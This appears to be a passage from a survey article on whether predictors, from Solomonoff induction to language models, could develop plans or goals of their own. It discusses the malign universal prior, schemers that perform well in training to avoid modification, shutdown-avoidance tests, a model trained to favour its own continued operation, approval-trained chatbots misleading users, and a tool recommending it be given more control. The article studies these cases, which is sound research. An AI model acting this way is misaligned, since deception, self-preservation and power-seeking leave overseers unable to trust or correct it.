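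*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the prior that would give them such an opportunity. Someone spends a year in a sealed room thinking about a problem, and other people use the predictor to get that person's answer in advance. If they act on the predicted answer immediately, a false one could do damage before the year is over.

In this story, only the inhabitants seek influence. The predictor adds up weights in the same way whether or not any program has inhabitants, and it would gain nothing from the decision. It includes the inhabitants' output in the average only because that output has fitted the data so far.

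### Why their program might count for more

The direct way to predict a camera's data is to simulate our universe and read off what the camera records. This program must specify the laws of physics, a rule for turning part of the universe into bits, and the camera's location among everything else the rule could read. The inhabitants' program also needs laws and a rule for reading the output. But the inhabitants copy only data that people are about to use with this prior for an important decision, so there are fewer possibilities to choose from. Participants in the debate call this reduction the "anthropic update".

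Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given set of inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses reduce the possibilities by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which saves 30 to 40 bits. With a saving of 30 bits and invented figures for everything else, the comparison could look like this:

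| What the program has to specify | Direct program | Program with inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| How to read the output | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Which data to produce | 100 bits | 70 bits |
| A universe whose inhabitants try this (one in a thousand) | – | 10 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 630 bits |

The inhabitants' program is 20 bits shorter than the direct program, so it gets about a million times as much weight for as long as it fits the data. This result depends heavily on the invented figures. If the inhabitants' program were 40 bits longer, the direct program would get about a million times as much weight instead.

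### One error at the wrong time

Suppose these are the only two programs left, and people ask the predictor whether the person in the sealed room will recommend building a certain machine. The direct program outputs "no", which is correct, and the inhabitants' program outputs "yes". The weighted average gives "yes" a probability of about 99.9999%, so people build the machine. When the person comes out a year later and says "no", the predictor rules out the inhabitants' program.

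This error is consistent with the limit on total error. The direct program is correct and 650 bits long, so the predictor's total surprise can't exceed 650 bits. It had used 630 of those bits while the data ruled out other programs, and the false forecast uses the last 20. From then on, every prediction is right. The theorem limits how many serious errors the predictor can make, but doesn't prevent one from coming at the most damaging moment.

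*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives tighter limits on the total error of later predictions. These limits depend roughly on how much information is still needed to specify the true rule, given the data so far, plus a correction. But assigning 99.9% probability to a wrong answer adds only 10 bits to the total loss, so even a small limit can allow a confident error.

Commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) point out that a program could give false predictions about options that people are unlikely to choose. As with the false forecast for the town square, no data would arrive to contradict these predictions, so the program would not be penalized for them.

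### Is the camera harder to find than the inhabitants?

One objection to the argument is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the program doesn't need an instruction to switch. Its code contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the switch happens because the universe's inhabitants decide to lie.

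The number of bits needed to locate the data is a more serious issue. In Wei Dai's version of the argument, which Wyeth quotes, the inhabitants' universe has the same laws of physics as ours, and they build a trillion copies of our planet. A program needs about as many bits to point to one copy as to the original. Together the copies would therefore have about a trillion times the original's weight, if enough civilisations build such copies.

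Wyeth had earlier rejected Christiano's argument, but came to take it more seriously because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that any real predictor is a machine inside the universe it predicts. The formula also allows for data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct program needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a predictor. The inhabitants' program can leave out most of these bits, because the inhabitants are interested only in places where someone makes decisions. Wyeth can't tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the inhabitants' universe.

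The inhabitants' influence on the predictor also shrinks over time, because whenever a likely moment for interference passes without any, the predictor rules out the programs that would have interfered at that point. Wyeth argues that the predictor would eventually learn that nobody was going to interfere, though this could take many years. Wei Dai answers that the inhabitants could abandon a copy after interfering with it and use the same computing power to start a new one that matched our history up to the present.

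### Can the inhabitants know how their universe is read?

Michael Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the inhabitants can observe their own universe, but not the rule that turns it into output. Suppose the program has 80 instructions for output, and each one is equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are then 3⁸⁰ possible rules, and nothing in the inhabitants' universe provides evidence about which is right. Having to guess the right rule at random carries a penalty of about 127 bits, far more than the saving of 30 to 40.

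In the same exchange, Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't have to pick one. They could ignore every rule that reads something they can't control, and send the same message in many ways at once. For example, they could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, run experiments at energies that never occur naturally, or build vast numbers of cameras. A version of Cohen's problem also applies to the direct program, because an ordinary camera or hard drive is hard to locate with a simple rule. If our universe ran on the rules of the Game of Life, reading the magnetism of one moving hard drive would take a great many extra instructions. A civilisation that knew this could build something much easier to read.

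Cohen also objects that a program could restrict itself to data used for important decisions without simulating any inhabitants, and would then contain no one with a reason to lie. Christiano's argument therefore works only if obtaining this restriction by simulating a civilisation takes less code than writing it into the program directly. Christiano's reply about cameras is convincing, since only the difference between the two programs' lengths matters, but neither he nor Cohen has calculated that difference for any actual programming language.

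Even if the inhabitants could send a message, they might want different things. If a hundred universes pushed a decision in different directions, their influence could cancel out. Xu answers that the weights fall so fast with program length that one universe might dominate. If its program were 10 bits shorter than the next, it would have about a thousand times the weight. Xu also suggests that a hundred equally simple universes could each interfere only 1% of the time, so that they would rarely conflict.

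### What the inhabitants can compute

To lie effectively, the inhabitants also need to work out what people in another universe will do with the prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, argues that they can't. They live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does. At most they could simulate people who use an approximation. They could influence that approximation only if their own universe were among the programs it runs. Their simulation would then contain a copy of their universe, running much more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reached the point at which someone reads its output, the inhabitants would have passed that point long ago and could no longer change the output.

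One reply to the post is that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes the others look unreliable and exploit it, without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist responds that a small gap between an exact calculation and a good approximation can change the result completely, especially when a system contains a model of itself. Similarly, the layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing is tiny compared with the atmosphere, but engineers who ignore it miscalculate the forces on the wing.

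The example of the experts shows that partial knowledge can be enough for manipulation. But one wrong bit would eliminate the inhabitants' program, whereas an expert can survive a few mistakes. Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision would include at least a million bytes, and the inhabitants would have to match all of them.

Nostalgebraist also argues that any practical approximation would favour fast programs. The "speed prior", for example, adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time, so a program that takes 10³⁰ steps is penalised by about 100 bits. The penalty would be heavy for a program that simulates a universe until life evolves, but also for one that directly simulates our own universe from its beginning. Rougher programs that predict the data without simulating a universe would probably score better than both. Xu thinks the penalty would help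 but might not be enough, because some universes could produce fast-working inhabitants.

### Does the argument apply to real predictors?

Others think that the danger doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle during a dispute with an alien civilisation. People ask it whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in. The oracle calculates that for every real crisis like this, other civilisations might run millions of simulated ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It also calculates that the simulators probably favour the aliens and would show it an approving president only if the humans gave in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve if they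 give in, so they do, and they lose territory.

Matolcsi mostly blames the question the humans asked. They asked only how probable each case was, when they also needed to account for how much was at stake in it. A decision in the real universe has far greater consequences than the same decision in a small simulation, so the humans should care about the real case even if it is improbable.

In a review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy also argues that the problem is general. For it to arise, a predictor must prefer simple explanations, have hypotheses directly about its own observations, and reason well enough about which universes are likely to contain simulators. Such a predictor wouldn't have to run those universes, so a penalty on slow programs might not protect it. Kosoy thinks a reliable defence would have to replace hypotheses about the predictor's observations with hypotheses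 about a world that includes the predictor.

Most of the debate has taken place in blog posts. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten of them, and Wyeth's is the newest. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but lists many conditions it must meet. The inhabitants' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and they must care strongly about other universes. Wyeth concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and Matolcsi thinks the issue probably won't matter in the real world for some time.

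That seems right for the predictors people can build now. Even if language models approximate Solomonoff induction in some ways, they do a limited amount of computation for each word, so they can't simulate a universe for long enough that life appears. The more practical concern is that training could produce an inner optimiser, which could predict well for a long time and then give a false answer when it mattered, without the model having to simulate a universe.

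## Planning and goals inside language models trained to predict text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train it on a huge fixed collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers have looked harder for planning and inner optimisers in language models than in any other predictors.

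Someone who says that a language model plans or has goals could mean any of four things. Suppose a model continues an email in which a shopkeeper asks a landlord for a lower rent:

| Claim | What it would mean for the email |
|---|---|
| Planning within the text | The model settles on the closing request early and picks earlier words that lead up to it |
| Internal search or learning | Before producing a word, its calculations compare several possible sentences, or fit a small model to the shopkeeper's style |
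| Modelling other people's goals | It represents the shopkeeper's wish for a lower rent and uses this to predict what comes next |
| A goal of its own | It picks words because they will make its future predictions more accurate, or bring about something else in the world |

The model would have a reason to gain data, compute or influence only if it had a goal of its own. It would need planning and search to pursue that goal, so evidence about those abilities is still relevant.

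### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming poems are a good test of planning because the end of one line restricts which word can end the next, several tokens later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of that line without planning and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

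The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", the word that sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

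They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about clouds and falling rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". This is good evidence of planning within a text, because changing the planned word changed both the ending and the words before it. How often the model plans is unclear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the plan.

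Three studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and makes the model write a context that suits that word. In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the largest model's features for the planned noun made it worse at this, and amplifying such features in models that had failed corrected many of their mistakes.

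The Qwen models planned less when they wrote couplets, preparing the rhyme at the end of the second line but not the words leading up to it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, but the words in between didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. The researchers took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model found a rhyming word more often than chance, which suggests that the lines had been leading up to their rhymes. The test also worked for lines written after the researchers had pushed the model towards another rhyme, so the two studies partly conflict.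 One possible reason is that Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search found only some of the rhyme features, which would have made their changes less complete.

A model also does not necessarily use a prediction that researchers can read from its activity. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of three families. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although with only five pairs of poems, the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. It had almost no effect in every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept taking information from the last word of the first line while they wrote the second.

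### Preparing for later words

Training can produce planning even though it scores each prediction only against the next token, because a transformer can use its earlier internal activity when it makes later predictions. Training therefore adjusts the calculations at each position partly to improve predictions at later positions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now that is useful only later, from "breadcrumbs", in which the calculations that help most now also happen to help later. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", blocking any adjustment that would change earlier calculations to improve later predictions. If myopic models perform as well as ordinarily trained ones, breadcrumbs are enough to explain that performance.

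They first built a task in which pre-caching was almost essential. The model received a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the latest one, but sometimes it had to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. Working out each sine as its number arrives is much easier than working out all ten at once. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, an ordinary model had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic one. A model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

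Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters:

| Training | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to activity at earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The loss is the average surprise, measured with natural logarithms, so the difference of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary one. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters.

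Training can favour pre-caching, in which a model stores information that will help it predict later tokens, and this makes planning possible. But training doesn't favour steering the text toward tokens that are easier to predict, because the training documents are fixed. A familiar proverb would be easier to predict than an unusual surname, but giving the proverb a higher probability doesn't put it in the document.

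Models also learn some features that look like preparation but arise for another reason. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked even squares that had no effect on the next move, though less accurately than squares that did. The researchers traced which parts of the training signal had produced this tracking. Pre-caching contributed, but probably less than the transformer's use of the same settings at every position. Once the transformer has learned to track a square for the moves where that square matters, it tracks the square at other times too.

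How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths held information about tokens much further ahead.

### Learning and searching inside a network

An inner optimiser is easiest to recognise when researchers know what calculation to look for. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, so a network had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers.

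Suppose the sequence begins 8, 4, 2, and each number is some multiple Φ of the one before. A learner can find Φ by reducing the total squared error on the numbers so far:

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)²

If Φ starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 raises it to 0.4, so the learner predicts 0.8 as the next number. A second step raises Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96, and further steps bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 1.

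Training the networks only to reduce their error on the next item produced a second learning process inside them, which nobody had programmed. A network with one simplified layer learned to carry out almost exactly one step of gradient descent. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, predictions improved along each sequence almost exactly as they would with three and seven steps of a related method.

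This supports the claim about internal learning but also shows how little that claim implies. The inner process's objective covers only numbers already in the sequence. No output can change those numbers, and the process starts again with the next sequence, so neither more data nor influence over the future would serve its objective.

Language models may not learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that showing LLaMA-7B examples in a prompt changed its outputs differently from training it on examples by gradient descent. A survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), described the evidence for inner learning on simple tasks as overwhelming, but found very little research on whether it extends to complex ones.

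Search seems harder for a network to discover than this kind of learning. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers had to find routes through branching graphs without writing down intermediate steps. They usually succeeded when the route was three steps deep, but their skill fell quickly towards zero as routes got longer. On the longer routes they still learned a useful local rule, but never the complete procedure.

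Training data that spell out the search procedure can greatly help a network learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a k-layer transformer that searches a graph and looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. The paper proves that gradient descent can find this solution when the training data contain suitable written-out searches. A network trained only to predict can therefore learn to search, much as the passive learner in the causal experiments learned by imitation how to experiment.

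### Modelling the people who wrote the text

Most text comes from people who wanted something, so a model that represents what they wanted can predict their words better. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer the approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that the resulting representations affect what the models predict next.

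Andreas gives the example of an encyclopedia whose authors hold incompatible beliefs. A model trained on all the articles learns to reproduce contradictory beliefs, so it has no consistent set of its own. But given the start of an article, it can infer what kind of author is writing and continue with statements that author would make. The beliefs belong to the author the model is predicting, and they change with the prompt.

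In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The network had learned to track the reviewer's attitude because doing so helped it predict the text. This is evidence that the network modelled other people, but no reason to think it liked or disliked any product itself.

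Even so, an accurate model of someone with bad intentions can be dangerous. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider using a language model purely as a predictor, by giving it the beginning of a document that would be useful if it existed. For example, a user could supply the title page of a textbook from 2050 that solves a problem nobody can solve today, and the model would predict the rest.

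The difficulty is that such a book may have been written by a powerful AI. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability to a future in which a powerful AI writes textbooks, and that this AI would be 20 times as likely as human authors to have found the solution. Once the prompt states that the book contains the solution, the probability of an AI author rises to 2/(2 + 0.9), or about 69%. If that AI would use the book to manipulate its readers, an accurate prediction of the book will also manipulate whoever reads it. As with the inhabitants of the Solomonoff prior, the goal belongs to the agent being predicted and not to the predictor.

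Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a language model for things that people could plausibly produce, and describing circumstances in which a powerful AI is unlikely to be the author. This limits what the method can produce, because the more impressive the requested work is, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. The model also has to treat the prompt as evidence about the real future. A base model trained only on documents from before its release might reasonably treat a textbook dated 2050 as fiction.

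### Could a predictor acquire a goal of its own?

The standard argument that training could produce a network that plans comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues. Training searches through possible settings for a network, and some settings make the network itself carry out a search. This can be an efficient solution. For example, a program that searches for the exit of a maze is shorter than one that stores the routes through a thousand mazes, and it also works on new mazes.

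A network that searches needs an objective, but training checks only the network's results, not the objective itself. If every maze in training has a green door at the exit, a network that looks for green doors gets the same score as one that looks for exits. The paper's most worrying case is a network that pursues another objective and performs well in training only to avoid being changed. Such a network would need an objective that extends beyond the next update to its settings, and it would have to understand that training is selecting it and expect the selection to eventually stop. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), it might also have a reason to seek power, which would help it avoid modification or shutdown. The inner learner that von Oswald and colleagues found doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because its objective ends with the sequence.

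The blog post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* applies a similar argument to systems trained only to predict. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions by their expected results. The post argues that fixed rules of thumb will not be enough in very hard domains, so training will favour general problem-solving, which consequentialists are good at. Such a system could come to pursue accurate predictions as a goal. Fixed training data would not rule this out, because a system with a good enough world model could work out how to influence its data or its computer and succeed on its first attempt.

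Critics replied that gradient descent would remove such a system before it became good enough to succeed. Training improves a network gradually, so a perfect schemer would have to develop from an imperfect one. Suppose the imperfect one mistakes training for real use once in a thousand forecasts, and then outputs 0.5 where the evidence supports 0.8. Each slip adds 0.09 to its expected squared error. In a billion forecasts it slips a million times, and each slip pushes the network's settings away from whatever caused it. Training could in principle correct this by making the scheming more careful, but removing the scheming would be a simpler change.

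Defenders of the post answered that early versions of the system wouldn't give themselves away. While the system is weak, honest prediction is the best way it knows to be accurate, so it behaves like a harmless predictor. By the time it understands its situation, it also understands that it should hide. The critics responded that this reasoning applies to any behaviour that appears only after training. A network that predicts perfectly in training and then crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip, would have the same training loss. The defenders need to explain why we should expect a consequentialist instead of one of these.

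Part of the exchange concerned predictors that developers retrain on data their own forecasts have changed. Write L_μ(m) for the loss of a model m on the data that appear while a model μ is in use. A performatively optimal model, such as a market forecaster that publishes 1, minimises L_μ(μ). The critics argued that ordinary retraining instead reduces

L_μ(μ) − minₘ L_μ(m)

which is how much worse the model does than the best model would on the same data. At the market, this is the part of the error that comes from misreporting, so it is zero for the honest forecast. One defender pointed out that a model could also reach zero by making the world so random that no model could predict it. The critics answered that training wouldn't lead there, because as long as any pattern remains, gradient descent favours predicting it and gives no credit for adding noise.

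The critics' reply is convincing for a schemer that makes visible mistakes while it learns. It is less convincing for a goal that doesn't affect any forecast during training, because there is no mistake to correct. But training doesn't directly favour such a goal either. It could appear only as a by-product of something useful, such as a general ability to plan. The planning researchers have found so far is more piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen found one mechanism for choosing "a" or "an" and another for rhymes, and they suggest that models learn each kind of planning separately when it reduces the loss enough. But the models they examined were small, and larger ones may plan more generally.

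### Choosing what to think about

The researcher Steven Byrnes has written since 2019 about these questions in self-supervised learning, where a system learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. He counts a system as an agent if it uses its world model to choose outputs even partly for their effects, including when its only goal is to answer a question well.

Byrnes therefore proposed a system that never considers the effects of its answers. Users could ask it how a person would most likely discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. To answer, the system has to predict what medical researchers would do, but it doesn't have to predict what anyone will do with the answer.

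Byrnes also noticed that a predictor can favour some outcomes over others without having any goal. Suppose an accident report has a 60% chance of blaming the weather, in one of 500 equally likely wordings, and a 40% chance of blaming the pilot, in a single standard wording. Each weather report has a probability of 0.12%, so a program that searches for the single most likely report will always blame the pilot, while one that draws reports at random according to their probabilities will blame the weather 60% of the time. The bias comes from searching for the most likely text, and the same model can be used without that search.

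Byrnes later raised the more fundamental problem that prediction alone may not be enough for a safe predictor to discover important new ideas. A mathematician working on an unsolved problem chooses which special case to try, notices that one approach looks promising and returns to it the next day. These choices are actions, although their immediate results are thoughts. Byrnes argues that making them well requires something that rewards useful thoughts, so a system capable of discovery would have to select its thoughts for a purpose. If he is right, a pure predictor might be safe only because it couldn't do the work people most want from it.

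A predictor can get part of this ability from records of people's thinking. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* mentions Searchformer, a network that Lehnert and colleagues trained in 2024 to imitate a standard search algorithm. It became better than the algorithm only after the researchers also trained it on the shorter of its own searches. This fits Byrnes's claim, since the network learned the method by imitation but needed selection by results to improve on it.

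A system can select thoughts for a purpose without selecting effects on the world. For example, a search for a proof can favour promising lemmas without favouring anything outside the calculation. This separation is less certain to hold if the system can also choose to run an experiment or rent a faster computer, because both could count as useful steps towards the proof.

### What reinforcement learning changes

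Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to make base models better at such choices. The model writes its own solutions to mathematics or programming problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers.

This removes one feature that made the original training so passive. When a base model in training gives too much probability to "a" before "accountant", the next word in the document is still "an", so the model makes its next prediction from correct text. When a model trains on its own writing, it has to continue from whatever it wrote. If it writes "a", it must choose a different noun or make a mistake, and the final reward depends on the whole text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, but they didn't test it.

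Maar and colleagues give some support to the idea. They found that models trained further to follow instructions generally scored higher on measures of planning than their base versions. However, the further-trained models were also better at rhyming, and the comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of further training. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to search through reinforcement learning. It also notes that search in language agents has mostly come from methods applied when the model is in use, such as exploring several lines of reasoning and backtracking. These results support the claims about planning and search but provide little evidence about what the model plans for.

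The evidence about goals comes from behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews tests in which models acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. It reports that researchers at the group Palisade suggested this behaviour comes partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. This is plausible because a model that stops early doesn't finish its task, so training could favour getting around interruptions. But the experimenters often told the model about an imminent shutdown or removed every acceptable way out, and the review warns against assuming the results show how models normally behave. Running the same model through the same scenarios before and after reinforcement learning would test Palisade's suggestion directly.

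Models can also learn such behaviour from text alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation and reinforcement learning can both lead to self-preservation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth protecting, then tested them in 36 new scenarios with conversations of up to eight turns. In one scenario, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of computer systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the change.

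That training did not reward staying in operation. The model learned to write like an assistant that wants to continue operating, and the habit carried over to situations it hadn't seen. The model could be modelling a fictional assistant's goals, or it could be starting to form a goal of its own. Prompting it to write as a different character should help distinguish the two. The wish to continue should disappear if it belongs to the assistant character, whereas a goal built into the model's own calculations should affect its outputs whichever character it is writing.

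The earlier experiments with chatbots trained on users' approval come closer to showing a goal about the world, because those models learned to mislead the particular users on whom it worked. Training had selected their outputs for an effect on people, which makes them agents in the sense used here. But this doesn't show that they represented approval as a goal, or that they would have sought it in ways they had never practised. A model can learn many separate habits that each earn a reward without having a general goal that connects them.

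## Systems that choose their own training data and computation

In ordinary training, a language model's developers decide which documents it sees and how much computing power it runs on. Some newer systems write their own exercises or their own training updates, and others decide how long to compute. People argued about whether this would happen, and whether it was wise, long before anyone built such systems.

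### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He objected that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given an existing dataset. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the user does the driving.

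Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a system a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. It searches for good actions, so it isn't a predictor in the sense used here. But it scores each route by what would happen if someone drove it, and ignores the effects of showing the route on the screen. A map program that counted the effects of its display might show a false traffic jam to keep drivers off a road.

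Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its dataset as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting more and explain why. People could later let it skip their review in areas where its recommendations had worked well.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human checks take up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so traders will want to remove the checks. He also argues that agents will be better at prediction itself, because they can choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run. For example, a classifier with 99 photos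 of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can request more photos of cats. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns the best possible agent, which a given amount of training may not produce.

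The choices on Gwern's list affect different things. A network that chooses which part of an image to process changes only its own computation, while one that chooses its next training example from an archive also changes its later parameters. Only a choice that affects the outside world, such as ordering an experiment, can bring in data or equipment that nobody had supplied. Developers can therefore get many of the benefits Gwern describes without giving a system any way to acquire resources.

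### The best plan and the forklift

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could recommend that it be given more control. Suppose a weather service asks a planning tool for the best way to reduce forecasting errors within its budget. The tool is itself one of the service's most useful assets, so the best plan may be to connect it to the ordering system and let it manage the instruments. Even a plan that doesn't say this openly might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same result.

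One commenter objected that a tool given a finite task wouldn't create an agent that keeps working afterwards, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but this doesn't limit what the plan contains.

That reply is right about a tool that searches through every kind of plan and counts itself among the resources. It doesn't apply to a map program, which searches only routes, or to a predictor that estimates how well someone else's plan would work. But a person who asked the predictor about thousands of plans and kept the best one would be doing the same search by hand.

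The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence has to come with agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it but doesn't decide what to lift. He estimates that learning to predict text would account for 99.9% of the computation in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. A system can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a result each time. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but he expects those agents to get most of their ability from predictors trained on static data.

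Developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2023, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date. A small share of the computation can also greatly change what a system does. Another commenter pointed out that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent, as they did with AutoGPT, and that competition pushes them to do so. This is compatible with Barak's argument, which is about where the ability comes from, not what people do with it.

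### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming exercises that the models wrote themselves. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The model has to work out the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

In each round, the training program gives the model some of its earlier exercises, and the model writes a different one. The program runs the new exercise in Python to get the right answer. It rejects code that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs when run twice. The same model then tries to solve the exercise, and Python checks its answer. Reinforcement learning makes the model better at both writing and solving exercises.

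A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for writing an exercise depends on s, the share of several trial attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With ten attempts, an exercise solved once gets a reward of 0.9 and one solved five times gets 0.5. If the model's true chance of success is q, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)¹⁰. This peaks at about 0.70 when q is 23%. It is only 0.09 when q is 1%, because all ten attempts usually fail. The reward is a rough substitute for the learning progress that some curious agents maximise, since it measures difficulty without checking whether practice helped.

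A 7-billion-parameter version, built on a model already trained on code, improved its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 selected problems. The researchers describe their method as using no external data, but this applies only to the self-practice stage, because the starting model had already learned from a large amount of human writing.

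Learning which exercises to write contributed only a little. In a separate comparison, the full method raised another 7-billion-parameter model's combined score from 39.8 to 46.8. The score reached 45.4 when the researchers trained the model only to solve exercises and prompted it to write them. The model therefore gained 5.6 of the 7 points without being trained to choose its data, so this result supports Gwern's argument only modestly.

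The only new information an exercise can provide is the result of running a program. The reward doesn't encourage the model to look for facts about the weather, and Python couldn't supply them. Code that gained control of the training machine could do more, which is one reason to block risky packages. Zhao and colleagues report what they call an "uh-oh moment", in which a model based on Llama wrote that its aim was to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. They don't report that it acted on this, but they say such systems still need oversight.

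### Practice without any human data

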